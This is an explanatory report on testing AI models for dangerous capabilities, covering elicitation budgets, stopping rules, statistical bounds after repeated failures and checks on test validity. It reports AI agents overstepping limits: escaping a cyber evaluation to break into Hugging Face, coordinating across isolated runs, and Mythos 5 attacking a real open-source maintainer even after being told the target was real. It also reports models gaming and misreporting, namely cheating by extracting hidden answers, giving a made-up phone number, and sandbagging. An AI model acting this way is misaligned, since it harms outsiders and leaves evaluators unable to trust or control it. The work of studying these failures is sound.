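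*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) argues that some recent models keep improving at budgets larger than any they had for a single task in training, which makes dangerous-capability evaluations much harder. The training records of such a model don't show how good it will get with a very large budget, so its developer has to pay for the experiment or extrapolate. An attacker who spends more than the evaluators did may get abilities that nobody has measured.

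#### Further training

Someone who has a model's weights can also train it to be more dangerous. OpenAI tested for this before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes the experiment, which used reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful attempts. For biology, the researchers trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and gave it a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve security challenges in a coding environment.

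The resulting model still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its High threshold in both fields. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance what was already available. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

OpenAI's researchers had better training methods and more hardware than most attackers, so the experiment is strong evidence about what a typical attacker could have done in 2025. It is weaker evidence about later attackers, who will have better methods and can still use the same weights. Scoring below o3 would also be less reassuring if OpenAI had rated o3's capabilities too low.

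Further training can also undo a safeguard that looks like a lack of ability. In October 2026, AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had left dangerous data out of the training set. Excluding the data worked well at first, but the protection didn't necessarily survive further training. Evaluators who test only the released version of such a model may therefore conclude that it lacks an ability that an attacker could restore.

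### Expert, automated and open-world testing

Automated tests are easy to repeat many times, so they are useful for comparing models and estimating how often they succeed. For the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI normally ran each task ten times per model. But an average over many tasks can hide the result that matters. When Anthropic had models write guidance software for simulated drones, Claude Opus 5's software hit a parked, brightly coloured car on 80% of launches. Across all nine settings, which included camouflaged and evading vehicles, it succeeded on only 20%. If success in the easiest setting is enough to cause the harm, reporting the 20% figure would understate the risk.

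Human experts can change their approach after seeing what a model does, and they can recognise a nearly correct answer that an automatic grader would mark wrong. But they are slow and expensive, and two experts may get quite different results from the same model. It makes sense to use them on tasks that the model partly completes in automated tests.

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes a third approach. In an open-world evaluation, an agent works on one or a few long, messy tasks, usually in a real setting, and people closely study what it did. Humans may help with obstacles unrelated to the ability under test, such as a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep bots out).

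For their first such test, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It succeeded, but needed one avoidable intervention after losing track of where it had stored some login details. The test cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on developing the app and nearly all the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had approved it. The researchers found from the logs that the agent had given Apple a made-up phone number. Checking only whether the app appeared in the store would not have revealed this.

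Kapoor and colleagues accept that such tests can't rank models, because results may vary more between runs than between agents. The tests are also hard to repeat because the internet changes. Human help makes it harder to tell how much the agent did alone. The tests are mainly useful for showing what an agent can do in favourable conditions, before it can do so reliably.

Evaluators of dual-use capabilities can't let an agent attack a real hospital, so they can look for a harmless task that needs the same skills or run the long task in a simulation.

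### When to stop looking

Elicitation has no natural end, since another prompt or a better tool might always help. Evaluators can still commit beforehand to rules for stopping.

1. *After a success.* Once the model completes the task in the conditions that the threat model describes, stop trying to prove that it can. Use the remaining runs to find out how often it succeeds and at what cost.
2. *At the attacker's budget.* If the threat model describes a gang that would spend $5,000 on a target, test up to $5,000. A state's budget may be out of reach, in which case the report should give the largest budget tested.
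3. *When more computation no longer helps.* Double the budget until two doublings in a row add less than a margin fixed in advance, such as two percentage points.
4. *When fresh testers add nothing.* Give the model to an expert who hasn't worked on it, with a week to beat the best score so far. Stop when two such experts in a row fail.
5. *When the agent leaves the permitted area.* End the run immediately, whatever the other rules say.

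The third rule can mislead when every score is zero. "The Last Ones", an AISI simulation of a 32-step attack on a company, takes a human expert about 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested solved it with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who tried 5, 10 and 20 million tokens would have seen three zeros and might have concluded that more computation didn't help. Counting how many of the 32 steps the model completed at each budget would show whether it got further with more tokens.

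AISI has also released a tool called optstop, which keeps running a test where the results are uncertain and stops once the estimate is precise or stable enough. This saves money, but if the prompt is bad, the estimate of what the system can do will be too low, however precise it is.

If the evaluators run out of money before the rules are satisfied, they haven't shown that the ability is absent. They can report that they didn't find it, and say how much computation, which tools and how many experts they used.

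### What successes and failures show

One genuine success is enough to show that a capability exists, so GPT-6.2 Astra's results on Zero Energy establish that a model can take over a hardened simulated network without human help.

The test conditions still limit what the result shows about real companies. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security staff to notice and respond to an attack, and its software lacked recent security updates. It was also small and had no cloud services. A configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore cautioned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies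 Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The result is more worrying for companies with weaker defences than for those with a capable security team monitoring for attacks.

Failures are harder to interpret because they depend on the testers as well as the model. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy. The model may lack the ability, or it may need better software, a bigger budget or a human to steer it, all of which AISI says could improve results. AISI also didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

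Reading the logs of failed runs can help narrow down why the agent failed. If it was still making progress when its tokens ran out, the evaluators should raise the budget. If the model refused, they were testing its safeguards rather than its capabilities, and if a tool crashed, they should fix it and rerun the test. The failure is better evidence of a real limit if the agent had time and working tools but kept trying ideas that an expert can see were hopeless, although a model might also do badly on purpose.

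Kapoor and colleagues note that the logs from a long task can contain hundreds of millions of tokens, and that even automated analysis may miss something important. AISI acknowledges that its results may generally underestimate the most that models can do.

### Realism and containment

Most steps that make a test more informative also make it more dangerous to run. An agent with no refusals, good tools, internet access and days to work has much of what an attacker would want. Evaluators therefore use a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* warned in August 2025 that models become harder to test safely as they become more capable.

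In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cyber evaluation and broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be looking mainly for information about how the test scored them. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

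AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an incident in its own testing, which AISI discovered on July 28. In ten of 122 runs of a cyber challenge with seven models, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and pressured its maintainer, who refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and has found no resulting harm outside the test.

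Nine of the ten runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 (about 21% of that model's 43 runs), and the tenth involved GPT-5.6 Sol. No agent had to escape the sandbox to reach the internet, because AISI had deliberately allowed access so that the agents could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models but didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough. It also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told.

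Follow-up tests suggest that an instruction might not have been enough. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 often carried on even when AISI told it that the target was a real person unrelated to the test. Anthropic replayed the run from a point partway through, when it had already gone wrong, and Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The 83% therefore doesn't measure how often Mythos 5 would do this in an ordinary test, but it does show that the original attack wasn't a fluke. AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

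Human red teams face a milder version of this problem. When a company hires people to break into its network, the two sides agree on which systems are off limits, and the testers risk losing their jobs or being prosecuted if they break the agreement. Evaluators can't rely on these penalties to restrain an AI agent, so they need technical barriers.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic said in August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. These pauses reduced the chance of another accident but delayed evidence about new models. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, before AISI had resumed those evaluations.

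By October 1, AISI had resumed most of its evaluation work. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations while they run, and reassessed the design of the tests and their environments. AISI's security team had noticed the July incident through general monitoring after the agents had acted. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the NCSC, had warned in response to the summer's incidents that detection after the fact would not be enough.

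Tighter controls could make scores less realistic. If the threat model includes an attacker who uses free software from the internet, an agent without that software may fail for a reason that wouldn't stop the attacker. Evaluators can reduce this problem by putting copies of common tools and manuals inside the sandbox. The agent then has most of what it would have downloaded but still can't contact anyone. Evaluators should list what they left out so that readers can judge whether it might have changed the result.

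### No known adversary to imitate

A Cold War red team could study Soviet equipment and doctrine. People who test a bank's security can copy criminal groups whose past attacks are on record. These teams may still be surprised, but they start with a fair idea of what the adversary can do. Nobody has a comparable record for a new general-purpose model, or a list of everything it might be able to do.

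A team that starts from known threats will mostly find abilities related to those threats. Kapoor and colleagues argue that this is why independent evaluations often find things that internal red teams miss. For example, a red team with a list of biological and cyber threats would have no reason to test how well a model can locate photographs, which Anthropic tested in its work on locating people. Given only a photograph, Mythos Preview guessed where it was taken with a median error of 37 kilometres. The best players of GeoGuessr, a game about recognising places, had a median error of 151 kilometres, though on different images. Anthropic thinks the Mythos models did so much better than Claude Opus 5 because they have better general knowledge and vision.

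Evaluators can make their tests depend less on what they expect. AISI built Zero Energy without planting an attack route, and the models found their own. It also helps to read logs for behaviour that nobody set out to test. In AISI's July incident, none of the runs was a test of cooperation, but one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left.

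Evaluators can also use records of real misuse to decide what to test. Anthropic's threat intelligence team had already caught people using its models for surveillance and weapons development, which was a reason to test those abilities more systematically. But these records only cover misuse that has already happened and that the developer noticed. They also reveal little about open-weight models, because people can run those on their own computers without the developer seeing what they do.

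## What repeated failures can rule out

A model that fails every run of a test might still succeed on the next one. Evaluators can calculate how high its success rate could be without making that many failures in a row surprising.

### The bound after zero successes

Suppose a model has the same probability p of completing a task on every run, and no run affects another. It fails one run with probability 1 − p, and n runs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, evaluators rule out any value of p that would produce so many failures less than 5% of the time. The highest value they can't rule out is the one at which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so

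p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After 60 failures in 60 runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the model's success rate is 4.9%, so the model might still succeed about once in every twenty attempts. For n runs without a success, the bound is about 3/n, or 5% for 60 runs, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. This approximation is a little too high for short tests. With ten runs it gives 30%, while the exact figure is 26%.

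The 5% convention describes how the test would perform over many uses. A model with a success rate above 4.9% would succeed at least once in more than 95% of 60-run tests. The probability that this particular model's rate is below 4.9% also depends on how plausible the capability was before the test.

Plant inspectors have the same problem when they check a shipment for pests. According to guidance from the North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO), sampling "can never prove that a pest is truly absent". It can only show, with known confidence, that the infestation is below a certain level.

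The usual error bars don't show this remaining uncertainty. The standard error of a success rate is √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the share of the n runs that succeeded, so it is 0 when every run fails or every run succeeds. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a study of a Chinese open-weight model, gives the comparison model GPT-5.5 a score of "100.0 ± 0.0" on 30 maths problems. But a model that solves 30 problems out of 30 could still fail on nearly 10% of similar ones, by the same calculation with successes and failures swapped. Most dangerous-capability tests are small and specialised, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that the standard methods work for benchmarks with thousands of questions but not for tests of this kind.

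### An attacker with more tries

Many attackers need to succeed only once. If each try succeeds with probability p, their chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When a model succeeds on 2% of tries, evaluators who run it ten times have about an 82% chance of seeing only failures (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82). An attacker who tries 200 times has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

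Combining the two formulas shows how much testing evaluators need. After n failures, the highest success rate they can't rule out would give an attacker with k tries a 1 − 0.05^(k/n) chance of succeeding. For an attacker with 20 tries, this gives:

| Failed runs, with no successes | Highest success rate not ruled out | Attacker's chance at that rate, in 20 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | over 99% |
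| 60 | 4.9% | 63% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 26% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 10% |

To show that an attacker's chance of success is below 10%, evaluators need about 28 failed runs for every try the attacker gets. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run on a simulated network at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty tries would cost an attacker $1,700, and the 570 or so failed runs needed to rule out a 10% chance of success would cost evaluators about $48,000. With the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, a run costs only about $1.19, but the attacker's $1,700 then buys about 1,400 tries, so evaluators still have to spend 28 times as much as the attacker. They can afford this if the attacker in the threat model is a hobbyist, but if it is a state, they will need evidence other than a count of failures.

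Some benchmarks report pass@k, the chance of success within k tries. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends estimating the success rate per try instead, with an interval around it. On maths benchmarks, this method gave more stable rankings of models and needed fewer runs. Evaluators who care about misuse can do the same, then convert both ends of the interval into the chance of success within the number of tries the threat model allows.

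All of this assumes that each try is independent and has the same chance of success. Suppose instead that a model succeeds on 20% of tries against one company network in ten and never succeeds against the other nine. Its average success rate is still 2%. An attacker who tries 200 different networks once each still has about a 98% chance of getting into at least one. An attacker who tries 200 times to get into one particular network has only a 10% chance, because the model probably can't break into that network at all. Retrying therefore helps an attacker who will accept any victim much more than one with a specific target.

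Evaluators should spread their attempts across networks for the same reason. Under this model, ten runs on one randomly chosen network would all fail about 91% of the time, compared with 82% for one run on each of ten networks.

### The results on AISI's network range

Ten runs can show that a model has a capability if some of them succeed. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs.

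For three successes in ten runs, an exact 95% interval of compatible success rates runs from about 7% to 65%. Three or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time at the lower end, as would three or fewer at the upper end. The interval is very wide, but for some decisions the lower end is enough. Even at 7%, an attacker with thirty independent tries at the same network would have nearly a 90% chance of completing the attack.

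In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs, with an interval of about 26% to 88%. The newer version succeeded twice as often as the earlier one, but the difference could easily be luck. If the two versions were equally good and their nine successes fell at random among the twenty runs, the newer version would get six or more of them about 18% of the time. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would have needed about 42 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

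The newer version of the model also completed AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 runs, which is further evidence that it was better. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial control systems, and the April version had never completed it when tested only weeks earlier. AISI warned at the time against concluding that the model was bad at attacking such systems, because the model had got stuck in the office-computing parts of the network and never properly reached the industrial ones.

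The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs, while AISI's May post reported 3 of 10. With only ten runs, one more success raises the estimated success rate from 20% to 30%, but the exact 95% confidence intervals, about 3% to 56% and 7% to 65%, mostly overlap.

Partial progress is more informative than a count of completed attacks. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in April, never finished the attack. If the two models were equally good, all three successes would have gone to Mythos Preview by luck about 11% of the time. But Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and Mythos Preview an average of 22, so Mythos Preview usually got further even when it failed. However, a model that gets stuck at step 12 never attempts step 13, so the 32 steps are not separate tests, and the model's score doesn't show whether it could have done the later ones. *How Inference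 Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats the range as a single task with nine milestones. AISI adds that where a model stalls doesn't show whether it lacked the hacking skill for that step or lost track of a long plan.

A thousand runs of The Last Ones would make these intervals very narrow, but would give almost no information about how much the success rate varies between networks. For this reason, AISI treats comparisons based on its ranges as weaker evidence than comparisons based on its larger set of short cyber tasks. Neither range had active defenders, and the models were not penalized for setting off security alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but couldn't say for sure how the model would do against well-defended ones.

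### How nuclear inspectors choose a sample

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can put a number on their chance of missing something. Suppose a state declares a store of containers of nuclear material. The inspectors can't measure them all, and they worry that the state has emptied some of them and falsified the records. They choose how many to measure with the rule

n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d)).

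Here n is the number of containers to measure, N is the number on the declared list, d is the number that would be defective if the state had cheated, and β is the acceptable chance of missing every defective one. The detection probability, the chance of finding at least one defective container, is 1 − β.

The rule follows from the same reasoning as the bound for AI tests. If inspectors pick n of the N containers at random, they miss a particular defective container with probability 1 − n/N. They miss all d defective containers with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the rule. With 200 containers, ten of them defective, and a 90% detection probability, β is 0.1 and n is 200 × (1 − 0.1^(1/10)) ≈ 41.1, so the inspectors measure 42. The exact answer is 41; the rule is approximate because each container they pick slightly changes the odds for the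 next. According to *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, the two answers never differ by more than three items in the cases that matter for nuclear inspections.

Inspectors calculate d from a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material needed for a bomb, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms. If each container holds 0.8 kilograms, a state would have to empty at least ten to get that much. This assumes that all containers hold the same amount. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines what happens when they don't. If some containers held more than others, and a state could get 8 kilograms from only eight of them, the inspectors would need to measure about 50.

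AI evaluators can't use this rule to decide how many tasks to test, because they lack most of what it requires. Nobody has a list of all the harmful tasks that someone might give a model, so evaluators have no value for N. The tasks they test aren't a random sample either, but the ones that somebody thought of and found safe to run, affordable and easy to grade. If the dangerous tasks are mostly hard to grade, testing more of the easy-to-grade ones won't help.

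No physical quantity determines d, either. A state needs material from ten containers, but an attacker may need only one method that works. If d is 1, the rule requires inspectors to measure 180 of the 200 containers to reach the same 90% detection probability.

Inspectors can usually tell whether a container is empty by measuring it, but a model may fail a task that it can sometimes do. Suppose evaluators did have a list of 200 tasks, and the model could do ten of them, each with a 20% chance of success per run. Running 42 randomly chosen tasks once each would have only about a 35% chance of producing at least one success, far below the 90% in the nuclear example. Running each of those 42 tasks ten times would raise the chance to about 87%, but would take 420 runs. Running all 200 tasks twice would take 400 runs and raise it to about 99%. If evaluators already have the tasks, trying more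 of them works better than repeating a few many times.

### Why related tasks count for less

Test tasks tend to come in related groups. Ten cyber tasks might all depend on the same type of software flaw, and a model that doesn't understand the flaw will probably fail all ten. An evaluator who counts these as ten independent failures will overstate the evidence.

Other sciences correct for this with clustered standard errors, which allow for results within a group being more alike than results from different groups. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies the method to language models. It treats the questions in a benchmark as a sample from a larger, unseen population, in which questions may come in groups, such as several about the same passage of text. Anthropic, where Miller worked, found that clustered standard errors on popular benchmarks can be over three times as large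 as ordinary ones. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, a benchmark with an error three times as large is only as informative as one with a ninth as many independent questions.

A common approximation for the effective number of independent results is n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of results, m is the number in each group, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. Suppose the 60 failures from the first example came from ten runs on each of six tasks. If ρ is 0, they count as 60 results, and the bound is 4.9%. If ρ is 0.5, they count as about 11, and the bound is roughly 24%. If ρ is 1, they count as 6, one per task, and the bound is 39%. The approximation is crude when there are no successes, but it shows that the same 60 failures can be fairly strong or quite weak evidence, depending on the correlation.

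Evaluators can't estimate ρ from a test in which every run failed, because identical results contain no information about which results tend to vary together. They have to estimate it from other data, such as an older test in which other models solved some of the same tasks.

The bootstrap, a popular way to calculate intervals for complicated data, has a similar problem. The evaluator draws thousands of new samples from the results and measures how much the average changes. If every run failed, every new sample will contain only failures, and the interval will be from 0% to 0%. This also happens with a hierarchical bootstrap, which first draws scenarios and then draws runs within them. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends that method for agents that operate a computer, after finding that drawing only from individual runs dramatically understates the uncertainty.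 AISI used a similar method, drawing both tasks and runs, to estimate the length of cyber tasks that models can complete.

A hierarchical model can avoid this. It estimates both the success rate for each task and how much the rates vary between tasks. It then moves each task's estimate towards the average for its group, and moves it most when the task has few runs. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a version for AI evaluations that is meant to work with fewer than 20 results per evaluation. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered about 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. A simple average over all the questions is about 78%, mostly because there were more reasoning questions. The hierarchical model put the overall rate at about 66%, midway between the two.

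Hierarchical models need a prior, an assumption about which success rates are plausible before the data come in. With only two groups of questions, or with nothing but failures, much of the estimate comes from the prior. Luettgau and colleagues reply that the prior is at least written down, so others can criticise it. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared four methods and found that hierarchical models gave the most stable estimates on a test of agents when there was little data. But a strong prior would also make estimates stable, even if it were wrong. Evaluators can test how much the prior matters by repeating the analysis with a few different priors and reporting whether the conclusion changes.

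Pulling estimates towards the average is also risky when the evaluator is looking for a rare ability. If a model solves one hard task once and fails everything else in the family, a hierarchical model will treat the success as partly luck. That may give the best estimate of how often the model would succeed again, but an attacker might need only that one task. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes optstop, a tool for ending tests early that has a safeguard against a related error. A long series of failures looks stable, so a tool that stops when results are stable might stop just before a rare success. Optstop therefore requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%. It cut the number of runs by 57–97% from what was planned without affecting the scores, but these trials used public benchmarks in subjects such as maths and writing. Savings that large seem much less likely on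 a dangerous-capability test where the model almost always fails.

Statistical models can also help evaluators decide how to spend the rest of their budget. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST, 2026) shows how to separate the sources of variation in results and estimate how difficult each question is. If most of the variation is between runs of the same task, repeating the tasks will narrow the interval. If most of it is between tasks, evaluators need to write new ones, which for something like The Last Ones means building another network.

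## Checking whether a test result is valid

The bounds and intervals in the previous section assume that every recorded success shows the ability and every recorded failure shows a lack of it. That assumption fails, however many trials were run, if the grading program rejects correct answers or the model saw the answers during training. Evaluators therefore need to look for faults before they interpret a score, and it helps to know which way each fault moves the score. A fault that raises the score can cause a false positive, and one that lowers it can cause a false negative.

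| Fault | Effect on the score | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers | Raises it | The model knows details that the task didn't give it | Ask for the missing details, then retest on unpublished tasks |
| Cheating | Raises it | A correct answer appears without the work that should lead to it | Read the log, close the loophole and rerun |
| Lenient grading | Raises it | Experts reject answers that passed | Have experts regrade a sample of passes |
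| Refusals | Lowers it | The model declines or gives vague warnings | Run a helpful-only version |
| Broken tasks | Lowers it | Strong models all fail in the same place | Have experts solve the task and regrade failures |
| Tool failures | Lowers it | The log contains crashes, time-outs or blocked requests | Repair the tool, confirm that a known solution passes, and rerun |
| Sandbagging | Lowers it | The score drops during training, or lags behind scores on related harmless tasks | Compare versions of the model and examine its reasoning and internals |

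A score can mislead even when nobody has leaked an answer or broken a rule. Kapoor and colleagues point out that any task precise enough for automatic grading is precise enough to train for. For example, a model that guesses when unsure will score higher on multiple-choice medical questions than one that admits doubt, but it will be a worse adviser to a doctor. Evaluators can detect this problem by testing the same ability in a different form.

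### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of a bug, and must write a fix that passes tests it isn't shown. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by removing faulty problems from an older benchmark. By early 2026 progress had slowed. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations or to flaws in the benchmark.

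OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its model o3 didn't consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. For example, one test looked for a function with a particular name, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that the description didn't ask for. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

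The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that were hard for o3. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could solve those 82 from the description alone, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and a model at 80.9% might have had very little room to improve.

But some models solved problems they shouldn't have been able to solve. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning drew on release notes that gave away a detail the tests required. OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5, question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. For one problem, Gemini 3 Flash needed only the ID.

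Together, these two faults could let a weaker model with more exposure to the problems outscore a stronger one. Faulty tests penalise a model that has to work from the description, while leaks help one that remembers the answer. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended the newer SWE-Bench Pro.

The auditors concentrated on problems that o3 often failed, so they were much more likely to find tests that reject correct answers than tests that accept wrong ones. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, found both kinds. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and human engineers judged 34.1% broken. The engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks was that the tests let incomplete fixes pass, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Both groups reviewed only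 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so they may have missed other broken tasks.

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If the engineers were right, only 65.9% of the tasks were sound, so the best model must have passed faulty tasks that made up at least 14.4% of the benchmark. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

Tests of dangerous capabilities are often private, which makes leaks less likely but also means fewer people can notice a broken task. Evaluators can guard against missing broken tasks by deciding beforehand how many passes and how many failures to regrade. Otherwise they will tend to investigate only the results that surprise them.

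### Cheating and the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. METR counts a model as cheating if it raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

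METR was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR estimates this from the model's success rates on tasks of different lengths, so it had to decide how to score the runs in which the model cheated.

| How METR scores cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval | What this assumes about the runs with cheating |
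|---|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | The model would have failed honestly |
| Not at all (it discards the runs) | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | The model would have done about as well as in the remaining runs on similar tasks |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given | The model would have succeeded honestly |

Suppose a model attempts one long task ten times. It succeeds twice and fails three times without cheating, and it cheats in the other five runs. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the evaluator discards those runs (two out of five), and 70% if cheating counts as success. Only the last figure is above 50%, so whether tasks of this length seem to be within the model's reach depends on how the evaluator scores cheating.

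Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. This is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or about five and a half years of full-time work. The estimate of over 270 hours is far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of what the model can do.

For an evaluator worried about missing a dangerous ability, 11.3 hours is the least cautious of the three estimates, even though it comes from the standard method and looks cautious. This is because a model may cheat on a task that it could have done properly. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the 11.3-hour estimate would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

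BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, provides some evidence that a model that cheated on a problem may still be able to solve it legitimately. After publishing its results for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic improved its cheating detector and found 11 problems that a team of the model's agents had solved in an unintended way. It blocked the leaked answers and ran the problems again, and the agents still solved 8 of the 11. Marking all 11 as failures would have been wrong for most of them. The proportion could be very different for GPT-5.6 Sol on long software tasks, but closing the loopholes and rerunning the tasks is the right check there too. This is more expensive when each run takes hours, and the model may find another loophole.

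METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of a task also affect how often models cheat. Evaluators could therefore state the rules more clearly and run the task again. If the model then succeeds without cheating, it has the ability being tested.

Cheating can also be evidence about an ability other than the one being tested. A model that breaks into a hidden part of its test environment has used a cyber skill, even if the test was meant to measure ordinary programming. Its score on that task is invalid, but the log should go to whoever is evaluating the model's cyber capabilities.

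METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol wouldn't enable fully automated AI research and didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is reasonable evidence that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, but a valid test of the model itself would be stronger evidence, because the trend can't be used to tell whether a particular model departs from it.

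### Refusals, tool failures and falling scores

An agent that can do a task may still fail it because it meets a CAPTCHA, reaches a request limit or gets stuck on a badly designed button. Kapoor and colleagues recommend dry runs to catch such problems. Evaluators can also check the test without the model by running a known correct solution through all of it. If that solution fails, the test is faulty.

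Faults of this kind are harder to notice when a model succeeds on some runs and fails on others. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic looked for tasks on which the model had got worse during training. It compared snapshots, which are copies of the model saved at different stages, and flagged a task if a fairly bad score from an earlier snapshot (the 30th percentile) was higher than a fairly good score from a later one (the 70th percentile).

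Eight of about 200 tasks met this condition. On three tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, later snapshots had refused to answer, and a helpful-only version scored highly. Two AI research tasks were close to their maximum score and easy to cheat on. The drop on one cyber task came from a quirk that didn't affect success when the model was allowed a longer session. Anthropic had no clear explanation for the remaining two, both related to weapons. The model had rarely refused them, and a brief investigation suggested harmless variation in its behaviour. That is plausible because a few large drops among 200 tasks could be chance, but a brief investigation isn't strong evidence.

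Anthropic used the best score from any snapshot of the model in its overall assessment. This reduces the risk of underestimating the model because the final version refuses or has lost a skill. However, the best score is also the most likely to be inflated by luck or an undetected leak, so it needs the closest check.

Sometimes evaluators can see that a low score is wrong but can't fix the test. Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 could time harmful actions to avoid detection, but lost confidence in the result after finding that the test had clearly failed to draw out the model's ability. Anthropic had no replacement test ready. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, would assume that future models have the ability. At the least, evaluators should record such a result as missing rather than low, so that nobody later cites it as evidence of safety.

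### Evaluation awareness

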